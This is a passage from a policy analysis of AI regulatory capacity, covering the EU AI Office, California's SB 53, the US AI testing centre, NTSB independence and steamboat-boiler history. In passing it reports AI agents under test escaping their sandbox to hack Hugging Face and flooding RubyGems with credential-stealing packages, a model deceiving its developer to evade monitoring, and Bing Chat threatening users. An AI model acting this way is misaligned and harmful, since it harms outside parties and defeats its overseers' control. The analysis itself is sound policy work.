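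The choice of department also matters, because the Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers and routinely handles licensing. In 2015 it created a licence for cryptocurrency businesses by regulation, using its existing powers over financial services. The AI office couldn't simply copy this, because its rules have to stay within the RAISE Act, but the episode shows how a department used to licensing may respond to a new technology. Funding from the companies removes one restraint on the office's growth, as the Frontier Model Division's fees would have done, though it also gives the companies a reason to lobby for a small office.

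### Brussels: both powers from the start

The EU did not try to limit its AI Office to an information role. The 2024 AI Act gave the Commission, acting through the Office, power to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order companies to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. These powers could be used from 2 August 2026. The Office is therefore no test of whether an information body tends to acquire such powers, because it had them in law before it received any incident reports.

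The EU AI Act shows how a duty can grow without new legislation or formal rules. The Act requires developers to report "serious incidents", but legislators wrote that definition for finished AI systems and never adapted it to the underlying models. It covers deaths, disrupted infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses whether the definition applied in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nobody was hurt, and "property" in the Act seems to mean physical objects, so under a literal reading OpenAI had no duty to report.

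The Commission had already dealt with this gap in its guidelines by also counting serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The guidelines don't bind companies or courts, but the Commission is the only enforcer of these rules, so a company that ignores its reading takes a risk. LawAI thinks the reading is right, because the duty exists so that regulators learn about dangers they can't see for themselves. Even so, the Commission extended the duty by interpreting the law, and denying it rule-making power would not have prevented that.

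OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. According to LawAI, it did not report an earlier incident in May, when its agents flooded a software library called RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of them designed to steal users' credentials. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain this. OpenAI may also have been afraid to report the incident, since the same institution collects the reports and imposes the fines.

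The EU's voluntary code of practice says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI suggests going further and protecting reporting companies from sanctions, as aviation does. The FAA's terms would be hard to apply to AI, because they cover only inadvertent violations. A company that tests a dangerous model with its safeguards off has acted deliberately, even if it did not intend the result.

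### What would enforce the limits?

A company that thinks an American agency has exceeded its mandate can go to court, and recent Supreme Court decisions have improved its chances. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told federal judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. For forty years, they had generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency also needs clear authorisation from Congress to claim a power of vast economic and political significance. A federal testing body that announced a licensing system based on a vague phrase about "safety" would probably lose.

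But courts can take a long time. In September 2020, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention banned many evictions nationwide, relying on a 1944 law that mentions measures such as fumigation and pest extermination. The Supreme Court ended the ban almost a year later, in August 2021. In the earlier example, customers gained $10 billion a year from a new AI model, so a year of unlawful delay would cost them $10 billion even if the company eventually won.

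Many disputes would never reach a judge. When officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, it had no order to challenge. A company that expects to submit its next model to the same officials may prefer a short delay to a lawsuit. A decision about one model may also look too small to raise a major question.

Courts constrain agencies even less when national security is involved. In 2026, the Defense Department used a 2018 law on supply-chain risks to exclude Anthropic from its systems, after the company refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The law covers the risk that someone will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to LawAI, two of three appeal judges read "manipulate" in a broad dictionary sense that requires no bad intent, and deferred to the department on whether the risk was significant. LawAI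 argues that Congress was worried about covert tampering, and that almost any deliberate design choice would fit the majority's definition. *Loper Bright* requires judges to interpret the law themselves, but it doesn't stop them from interpreting it broadly. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

The doctrine is also federal, so it doesn't control how California's courts read SB 53, and the act itself requires them to construe it "liberally" to achieve its purposes. LawAI favours the broader view of reportable incidents in the EU partly because European courts consider a law's aim as well as its wording, but it warns that the scope of the reporting duty remains uncertain.

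Legislators can enforce a limit more directly by refusing to fund anything beyond it, but this can also deter work that the limit allows. In the best-known example, Congress barred the CDC in 1996 from spending its injury-prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control". It also cut the agency's budget by $2.6 million, the amount the CDC had spent on firearm research the year before. The wording did not forbid research, but officials avoided the subject for more than twenty years, and Congress provided new money for it only in 2019. The restriction kept the agency from campaigning, but it also led the agency to collect much less information than it might have. A similar ban on "promoting AI licensing" could leave testers afraid to publish an alarming result.

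Where neither judges nor budgets restrain officials, they may still hold back because they would lose something by overstepping. This protects pilots, whose cooperation the FAA needs. It would also protect companies that voluntarily let a government test their models, because they could stop taking part. A legal duty to take part makes the information more reliable but removes this protection.

### Other bodies and later legislatures

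A more basic weakness is that even a perfectly enforced mandate binds only one body. An example arose in California within fourteen months of SB 53's signing.

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance in its heading. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has found.

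SB 53's limits don't block this lawsuit, because the act leaves duties and remedies under other laws intact. Bonta also used his own subpoenas to seek information from OpenAI, and CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that he accuses the company of answering with little more than blog posts and redacted messages. If he wins, a court could control how a frontier developer tests its models, although the office that receives incident reports has no such power.

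The Attorney General could probably have brought the same case without SB 53, because his general powers are much older than the act and OpenAI had announced the attack publicly in July. The lawsuit therefore adds little or nothing to h, the added risk of restriction.

Two days later, the state government proposed changing the law. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends mandatory state safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and the power to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the state would license auditors and companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents.

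Lawmakers have drafted bills based on these recommendations. On 1 December, Newsom said he would issue an order the following week so that agencies could start preparing before any of the bills passed (Wolffe 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "real shutdown authority into the law". Nothing in SB 53 could have prevented any of this, because a legislature can't bind the next one by ordinary statute.

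The sequence looks much like the one the foothold objection predicts. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026) calls SB 53 a compromise that required transparency rather than control. In September 2026, Newsom signed two more laws on outside auditors, neither of which required companies to use them. The November proposals would make independent testing compulsory. Newsom had also asked how outsiders could verify the safety frameworks that SB 53 already makes companies write, so some of the new duties would build on the old ones through Volokh's cost-lowering mechanism.

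There is less evidence that the reporting office drove the change. The state consulted the office on the proposals, but Newsom had asked for them after AI agents attacked outside companies. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* notes that his September order only asked experts to consider a shutdown mechanism. The idea came from SB 1047, which legislators wrote before California had any AI reporting office. A CSIS analysis that ran to June 2026 found that the kill switch had lost support and that none of the newer state bills it studied in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York included one. A few months of alarming incidents then revived the idea. If those incidents revealed a real danger, some of the proposed restrictions may be warranted, and warranted restrictions would not count towards h.

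Suppose, for illustration, that an AI office with no limits has an h of 1%. Of this, 0.4 percentage points come from its own rules and lawsuits, 0.3 from other bodies that use its reports, and 0.3 from later legislators who build on its work. A mandate that completely stops the office from regulating removes only the first part. The remaining 0.6% is still three times the break-even value of 0.2% in the earlier example without danger. A strict limit on the use of reports could remove another 0.3 points, but the measure would still fail because the remaining 0.3% is above break-even.

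### Too narrow to see the danger

Supporters of reporting duties have the opposite complaint about SB 53. LawAI, the institute where Winter and Bullock work, argues that the law is too narrow to inform anyone about incidents like the Hugging Face attack.

The act defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury. The third kind is catastrophic harm, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", which LawAI thinks a developer can't judge with confidence. An agent could therefore break out of its test environment and attack another company, or a foreign government could steal a frontier model, without triggering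 a report to the state.

The definition of a reportable incident is narrow partly because of a political bargain. A California Assembly committee analysis from September 2025 lists amendments that limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. These amendments spared companies from reporting false alarms but also removed much of the early warning that makes a reporting system useful.

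When an incident qualifies, the developer must report only the date, the reason it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The act gives the emergency office no power to demand a technical investigation. Large developers also send the office regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, but LawAI points out that a company that assesses less has less to send. The duty applies only to models above 10^26 operations, and public data isn't enough to determine whether the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was that large.

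LawAI's proposal would require companies to report observable events, such as an autonomous cyberattack or the theft of unreleased weights, whether or not anyone was harmed. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those still in training. The emergency office could compel records and testimony, examine systems with outside experts, and add new kinds of reportable incident by regulation.

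These are reasonable answers to real gaps, but an opponent would have predicted that a modest office would prove inadequate and that its supporters would then want to give it investigators and flexible definitions. Winter and Bullock defended reporting duties partly on the ground that they aren't major powers prone to abuse, and a power to compel testimony is closer to being that kind of power.

The earlier formula helps to explain why the two sides can't agree on how narrow a mandate should be. In the example with a 1% chance of danger, capacity had an expected value of $1 billion. A narrow mandate that makes the body miss half of what it needs to see would remove $500 million of that value. If an unwarranted restriction costs $10 billion, narrowing the mandate is worthwhile only if it reduces h by more than five percentage points. A person who thinks h is 1% to begin with will never accept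 that trade. Someone certain that the danger won't arrive will accept it for almost any reduction in h, because they think capacity has no expected value to lose.

Supporters and opponents may find it easier to agree if they consider a body's access to information separately from its power to act on it. Legislators could give an office broad access to incident reports and test results, but bar it and any agency it shares them with from using that information against the company that supplied it. If the office needed to require reports of a new kind of incident quickly, it could issue a regulation that would lapse after a year unless the legislature confirmed it. Opponents would still have to accept that legislators will read the reports, since preventing that would defeat the purpose of collecting them.

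## What became of the US testing centre, and would independence have helped it?

The US testing centre has always been able to learn about AI models but has never had the power to restrict them. It has existed for three years under two presidents, so its history is a direct test of the prediction that such bodies grow.

### A reporting duty that lasted fifteen months

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, created the first American reporting duty for frontier developers. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. A company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the protection of the model's weights and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower.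 In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reports. Winter and Bullock compare this rule to an occasional email.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the permanent rule never took effect. The duty had lasted less than fifteen months and had not led to any restriction. Trump could end it on his own because Congress had never passed it into law.

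The order's threshold of 10^26 operations outlived it and is used in SB 1047, SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. Legislators could copy a number that the industry already knew instead of arguing about where to set one. This is a small case of Volokh's cost-lowering mechanism, and it suggests that a definition can be a foothold even after the government has dropped the policy behind it. The effect on h, the added risk of restriction, was probably slight, since these legislators could have chosen another threshold.

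### Three names and a flat budget

The Commerce Department founded the centre inside NIST in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, to develop measurements for frontier models, work with other countries on reducing risks and advance the science of testing. *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 and announced that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The institute had never had the power to limit anyone. Its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, fits Trump's order that the executive branch replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes.

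The centre was renamed, but its budget has changed little. It receives $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. That is the same as in mid-2025, so inflation has slightly reduced its value. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article that favours a stronger centre, puts this year's funding at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund.

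The centre took on more work through the testing agreements of May 2026, but the Commerce Department then removed the description of them from its website without explanation. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

It also lost two directors within four months. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer reported that people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November the centre still had no permanent leader.

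The centre also had little influence over the restrictions of June 2026. Its staff seem to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department forced the model offline. But Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle between people close to the president, including his chief of staff, the Treasury Secretary and David Sacks. They could have made the same decision if the centre had not existed.

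This is good evidence against the idea that testing bodies grow automatically. After three years, the centre has no new powers and no larger appropriation, and it has lost its public voice. But Ball's horizon was ten to twenty years, and for most of those three years the centre was part of an administration suspicious of AI regulation, so its history doesn't show how such a body would develop under a president who wanted to regulate.

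### The move towards the White House

In October 2026 the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

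Some people expect the change to bring the centre more attention and money. Critics fear that the White House will alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Another danger is that a test becomes a condition of release, which can happen more easily if the testers work for the officials who decide whether to ask for a delay. Kratsios and Cairncross run the two offices that asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 in June.

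The pressure would come from above rather than from the staff, as with the testing of GPT-5.6. A small, weak testing body can therefore add to h if someone more powerful can take it over.

### A better-funded body in London

The United Kingdom founded its own evaluation body in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

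| | US testing centre | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | Roughly $80 million to $90 million |
| Staff | Small | More than three times as many |
| Power to restrict models | None | None |
| Vulnerabilities credited to it in the developers' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable | None | Several |
| Links to the centre of government | Informal reporting to a White House office | Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister |

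The British funding figure is an inference from two comparisons. The Associated Press says the American budget is about one-eighth of the British one, while Transformer says the British institute has almost six times the funding. The two probably differ only in whether they count the loan, since eight times $10 million is $80 million and six times $15 million is $90 million.

Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election. The new government had a large expert institute that could help it regulate, but two years later the institute still had no direct regulatory powers. This counts against the view that capacity and political will together soon lead to licensing, though two years is a short time for legislation.

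The institute does have influence. Transformer reports that it contributes to the work of regulators and cooperates with the National Cyber Security Centre, and that a former official of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. These connections make the institute useful but less independent of the government. A body further from ministers might have found the same flaws but had more trouble getting anyone to act on them.

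### Independent of whom?

An evaluation body can be independent of the companies it tests, of the president, or of whoever regulates the companies, without being independent of the other two.

Taxpayers fund the American centre, which gives it some independence from industry. But it tests models by agreement, so a company that dislikes its findings could stop cooperating. In March 2025 OpenAI suggested turning the institute into a single "front door" to the federal government, which would spare companies from having to follow differing state laws. OpenAI has since asked policymakers to give the centre more money. Depending on a company for both access and political support gives the centre a reason not to offend it.

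In 2026 the White House removed a director and the administration stopped the centre's publications, which showed how little independence the centre had from the president. A president could use the same control to make testers exaggerate a danger or to stop them from reporting one.

Independence from a regulator means that the people who test what a model can do don't decide whether to restrict it. The centre is in the Commerce Department, as are the officials who imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable. The department also exists to promote economic growth, which may conflict with safety. According to Transformer, some legislators have discussed moving the centre to the Energy, State or Defense Department.

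Executive Order 14409 has a related weakness, because the director of the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and applies it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that outsiders cannot catch mistakes, and proposes giving part of the assessment to federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they depend on the Defense Department rather than on money from AI developers. The proposal would therefore give assessors more independence from industry than from the government.

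### Crash investigators without a rulebook

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the usual model for an investigator that cannot make rules. It began work in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In 1972 a cargo door broke open on a DC-10 airliner over Ontario, and the board recommended changes to the aircraft. The FAA let the manufacturer handle the problem through voluntary repairs. In March 1974 another DC-10 lost its cargo door near Paris and crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

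Later that year, Congress passed a law separating the board from the department, reasoning that an investigator may have to criticise the regulator. The board has five members, no more than three of them from the same party, and the law allowed the president to dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The board can demand evidence but cannot order an airline or railway to change anything. The Secretary of Transportation must reply to its recommendations within 90 days and explain any refusal.

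The board has long reported that recipients adopt more than 80% of its recommendations. This is impressive for a body without regulatory power, but the board itself judges whether a response is acceptable, and small changes count as much as large ones in the figure. Adoption can also take decades. In 1970, the board began recommending systems that automatically stop trains before they collide. Congress required them on many lines in 2008, after a crash in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020.

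The NTSB has been an independent agency for half a century without gaining the power to make safety rules. But an investigator can cause regulation without that power, because others adopt its recommendations. Much of that regulation is probably warranted, since it usually responds to a crash whose cause investigators have established. An AI evaluation body would often have to judge harms that haven't happened, so its recommendations would be harder to check. There would also be no AI equivalent of the FAA to receive them, so the body might send them to Congress instead.

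### What the Supreme Court has left

American law now protects the heads of independent agencies much less than it did when Congress designed the NTSB. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot prevent a president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The commission makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, all of which the majority considered executive powers. The Court overruled what remained of a 1935 decision that had protected such officials. On the same day, it upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Federal Reserve's distinct history.

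Chief Justice Roberts left open what happens to bodies that have no executive power. He cited an earlier case that contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may only help Congress to legislate. The latter sound like the powers of an evaluation body. In December 2025, according to the National Law Review, a federal appeals court had also suggested that protection might survive for agencies with purely advisory functions, such as the Commission on Civil Rights.

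A case about the NTSB soon tested this possible exception. In May 2025 the White House had dismissed one of the board's members, Alvin Brown, in a short email that gave no reason. His lawyers at Democracy Forward (2025) argued that Congress could protect members of expert boards that lack substantial executive power from dismissal. Judge Dabney Friedrich rejected this argument on 31 October 2026, holding that the NTSB's members wield executive power, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*. Brown's term had only two months left by then, so winning would have had little practical effect.

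The ruling comes from a trial court, and the NTSB does more than investigate. For example, it decides appeals from pilots whose licences the FAA has suspended. A body that only tested AI models and published the results would have a better claim to the exception than the NTSB. If it later gained the power to make rules or sue companies, its leaders would probably lose their protection from dismissal.

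Congress therefore has to choose between giving an AI agency power and making it independent. A federal agency that could refuse to license a model would have to answer to the president. Conner fears that an administration will favour friendly companies, and independence can no longer protect a federal licensing system from that.

The testing centre's director has an even weaker position, as the head of a unit inside a department rather than a member of a board. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the decision leaves doubt about whether Congress can protect officials whom department heads appoint. It lists other ways to limit a president's influence over an agency: requiring the Senate to approve appointments, a board to have a quorum before it acts, or decisions to have votes from both parties.

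These rules would make it harder for an AI agency to impose restrictions, which should appeal to people worried about footholds. But they also make an agency easier to disable. The National Law Review notes that dismissals in 2025 left two labour boards with too few members to act. The NTSB also needs a minimum number of members to act. In March 2026 Trump dismissed a second member, Todd Inman, leaving the board short-staffed during more than 1,000 investigations (Funk 2026, *Trump fires NTSB member who calls it a ‘political hit job’*).

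It may be easier to protect an evaluation body's findings than its director. Congress could require the testing centre to publish a summary of every assessment within 60 days, leaving out trade secrets and information that would help an attacker. The Congressional Research Service says the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies do their work. Under such a law, the administration could still have replaced the director in 2026, but it could not lawfully have stopped all publication.

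Another possibility is to put the body under Congress, as the Office of Technology Assessment was. The president could not then dismiss its head, but the body could not enforce any duty against companies, and Congress could defund it just as easily.

### Harder to capture, harder to close

The testing centre's weakness would reassure some opponents of AI regulation, because a new president who disliked its emphasis on safety was able to change it within five months. Political control makes a body easy to misuse but also easy to correct or close, so independence has a drawback even for people who worry about capture.

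A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose that a sound body goes wrong with probability a each year, either because companies capture it or because its staff start pressing for unwarranted restrictions. Once it has gone wrong, politicians correct or replace it with probability d each year. In the long run, the share of years in which the country has a bad body is

a / (a + d).

As an illustration, a dependent body might have a = 4% and d = 25%, while an independent one might have a = 1% and d = 5%. The independent body goes wrong a quarter as often, but in the long run it is bad 17% of the time, compared with 14% for the dependent one, because it is harder to put right. Independence helps in the long run only if it reduces a by a larger factor than it reduces d.

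If both bodies start out sound, however, the independent one does better in the early years. After ten years, the chance that it has gone bad and stayed bad is about 8%, compared with 13% for the dependent one. The independent body becomes the worse choice only in the 29th year. This is an argument for combining independence with an expiry date, since a body that must win renewal after ten years would keep most of the early advantage and have less of the later disadvantage.

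Independence from the president can also increase legislators' influence. In *Slaughter*, the majority argued that agencies insulated from the president often become more subservient to Congress. In Ball's story, the teachers' union works mainly through legislators who control the AI office's budget, so protecting the head of such an office from dismissal would do little to stop the union.

### Private evaluators under public supervision

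Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a different arrangement in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the required results, such as a maximum acceptable rate of a given harm. Private organisations would develop ways to achieve them and apply for a government licence to act as regulators. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The government would check whether each regulator was getting the required results, and could withdraw its licence if not.

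Private organisations can pay AI experts more than NIST can, and they can change their methods without waiting for legislation. Having several private evaluators instead of a single public body also eases the trade-off between capture and abolition, because the government can remove one bad evaluator without closing the whole system.

The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient evaluator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy for a similar problem in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Auditors whom the plants chose and paid tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For other plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their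 pollution. AI evaluations are harder to check than chimney readings, but evaluators could still be assigned at random and paid from a central fund.

Even so, private evaluators don't remove the need for public capacity. Someone in government has to know enough about AI to recognise a bad evaluator, and the power to license evaluators is a possible foothold. The evaluation companies would also have a financial interest in keeping their services compulsory, which would give them a reason to lobby for more regulation. An objector might still prefer this arrangement because no single office would decide which models were safe.

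### Plans for a larger centre

Several proposals would enlarge the testing centre or give it a firmer legal basis. None had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Yearly funding | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | Puts existing tasks into law and orders a study of further powers and a move out of NIST |
| Fist and Khan's recommendations | At least $84 million | Adds planning for dangerous thresholds in automated AI research |
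| Draft Great American AI Act | $100 million | Moves the centre out of NIST and lets it license auditors of AI models |
| "CAISI+" proposal | $67 million to $155 million | Adds secure computers, crisis warnings to the president and a study of new legal powers |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Not specified here | Lets the centre limit how fast a developer's models improve |

The AI Security and Innovation Act is the most modest proposal. Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, told Transformer that it would let the centre do roughly what it does now, "a little bit better, and a little bit more". Transformer argues that a basis in law would make it harder for a hostile administration to remove the centre. An objector would notice the study of further powers, because it calls for a plan to expand the centre before anyone has shown that its existing tasks are inadequate.

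The draft Great American AI Act goes further by requiring frontier developers to employ an auditor licensed by the centre, though they could ignore the auditor's recommendations. The draft therefore resembles Hadfield and Clark's system without the requirement to achieve a particular result. Models would not need a licence, but auditors would, so Guha and colleagues' warning about compulsory accreditation applies to them.

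The "CAISI+" plan comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. The new centre would need $155 million to $275 million to set up, on top of its yearly budget. It would begin with a five-year authorisation, and Congress's auditors would review it in the third year. Its supporters are clearly planning a second stage while proposing the first. They already expect the centre's core functions to become permanent, and they ask the White House to consider whether the government needs powers to demand incident reports, gain access to models or oversee computing resources.

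These proposals partly confirm the skeptics' prediction. The centre has no regulatory power, and the proposals would give it more money, a permanent basis and, in the SAFE AI Act, authority over developers. But the pressure for these changes comes from legislators, think tanks and companies, and there is no sign that the centre's staff are campaigning for them. That fits poorly with Niskanen's model and with Ball's account of officials looking for work.

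It is also unclear how much the centre's existence matters to these plans. Hawley and Blumenthal would put compulsory testing in the Department of Energy, which suggests that legislators who want a testing regime can place it elsewhere. The centre may have more effect on where Congress puts new powers than on whether it creates them, and only the latter effect belongs in h.

The centre's existence could matter more in an emergency, when legislators have little time to design something new. Bullock told Transformer that nothing might happen for a while, but that interest in strengthening the centre could rise suddenly after "some scary thing happens". He supports building capacity, yet he expects a crisis to have the same effect that an earlier one had on American drug law.

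## Would doing without capacity lead to less restriction?

If a frightening accident would bring AI rules anyway, opponents of those rules have to consider how a government without trained staff, test results or agreed procedures would respond. Supporters of capacity building argue that it would still act, using the bluntest power it had. If they are right, capacity would make unwarranted restriction less likely, so h, the added risk of restriction, would be negative. Capacity might also lower R, the cost of a restriction, by replacing a ban with something milder.

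An early version of this reply appeared in the comments on Dean Ball's 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional. The reader who made it expected that, without an agency, politicians would respond to a scandal by passing a broader and worse law, and thought "minimal regulation now" might be needed to prevent that. The scandal might involve a teacher who used AI to help cover up a crime, or people who tricked a chatbot into racist abuse. In the reader's view, an existing agency would make a small concession to be seen doing something, whereas a new law would come out of a moral panic and be subject to the same bad incentives.

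In an answer that appears to be his, Ball called this a reasonable concern. He thought that industry and policy analysts could deal with such risks in advance at a much lower cost than a permanent agency, and that the Attorney General or law enforcement bodies could handle narrow interventions. He also expected that if catastrophic risks appeared, a new or existing federal agency would gain powers. He and the reader therefore agreed that a real disaster would bring regulation, but they disagreed about scandals and false alarms, and about whether people who work only on AI would make the response milder.

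The reader didn't much want an agency either. Their first choice was for courts to treat AI models' output as protected speech, which would make an agency unnecessary.

### Waiting for evidence that nobody collects

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that companies have reasons to keep much of the evidence of harm from AI private, so it won't turn up by itself, as people who want evidence before regulating often assume it will. Microsoft's Bing Chat, announced in February 2023, sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, since an injured person's lawyer may later show the document to a jury. A clean record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it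 exploded in 1986.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require the label now. Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures that would produce evidence, including public AI institutes, registration of models, risk assessments and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States only one, its testing institute.

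This is a good argument that capacity leads to better-informed decisions. Capacity leads to fewer unwarranted restrictions only if the information it produces reassures officials more often than it alarms them. The no-regret test concerns a world where the danger never arrives, so sound tests of AI models there should mostly reassure officials. But people who test models also find problems that nobody else would have noticed.

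Suppose, for illustration, that every alarm is false. Without tests, two alarms occur in a decade, and officials impose a restriction after each. With tests, officials recognise four out of five alarms as false, but the testers' findings raise the number of alarms to six. The expected number of unwarranted restrictions falls from 2 to 6 × 0.2 = 1.2. If testing raised the number of alarms above ten, it would lead to more unwarranted restrictions than having no tests.

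Casper and colleagues also answer the foothold objection directly. They accept that "regulatory and liability creep are real phenomena", but argue that stricter rules would follow only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy shouldn't protect itself from its own information. This is a fair answer to anyone who wants to keep the public ignorant, but it doesn't cover Volokh's cost-lowering mechanism, which can change a legislator's vote without any new information about AI, or Ball's story, in which officials use safety documents to serve a teachers' union.

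They call the risk of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" compared with the large-scale risks of AI. That comparison can't persuade people who doubt those risks, and the no-regret claim was addressed to those people.

### What Congress did about exploding boilers

The first American federal safety regulation covered steamboats. Congress returned to the problem several times as knowledge of boilers improved, so the history gives some idea of how a government acts with and without information.

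| Year | Disaster | What Congress had to go on | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1824 | *Aetna*, 13 dead | Almost nothing | The House discussed barring high-pressure engines, then dropped the idea |
| 1830 | *Helen McGregor*, about 60 dead | Competing theories | Federal money for experiments; an inspection bill failed in 1832 |
| 1838 | *Moselle*, 151 dead | Results of the experiments | Compulsory inspections without any criteria |
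| 1852 | *Henry Clay*, at least 70 dead | Wider knowledge of the experiments, and 14 years of poor inspections | Pressure tests, safety equipment, and licences for engineers and pilots |

The 1824 proposal is the sort of blunt measure that supporters of capacity fear. Steamboats on the western rivers depended on high-pressure engines, which many people believed were especially dangerous. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites a congressional report of the early 1830s which found that low-pressure boilers had caused more injuries. Banning high-pressure engines might therefore have done great damage for little gain in safety. But the resolution died, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, because the session was nearly over and members had virtually no information about engines and boilers. This counts against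 the claim that uninformed governments use the bluntest power available.

The money granted after the 1830 disaster is generally considered the first federal grant for scientific research. It went to the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, where a team spent five years on experiments that included blowing up boilers in a quarry. The team disproved the popular theory that water in an overheated boiler turned into explosive hydrogen. But only 500 copies of the report were printed, and few people on the rivers knew about it until 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents reprinted long extracts in an edition of 10,000.

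The 1838 law was weak. Local judges appointed the inspectors, whose only income was the $5 owners paid per inspection, and many inspections were careless or fraudulent. Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect on safety. The 1852 law required inspectors to test each boiler every year at one and a half times its working pressure. The researchers estimate that explosions per passenger-mile were about 65% lower under this law than the existing trend would have produced.

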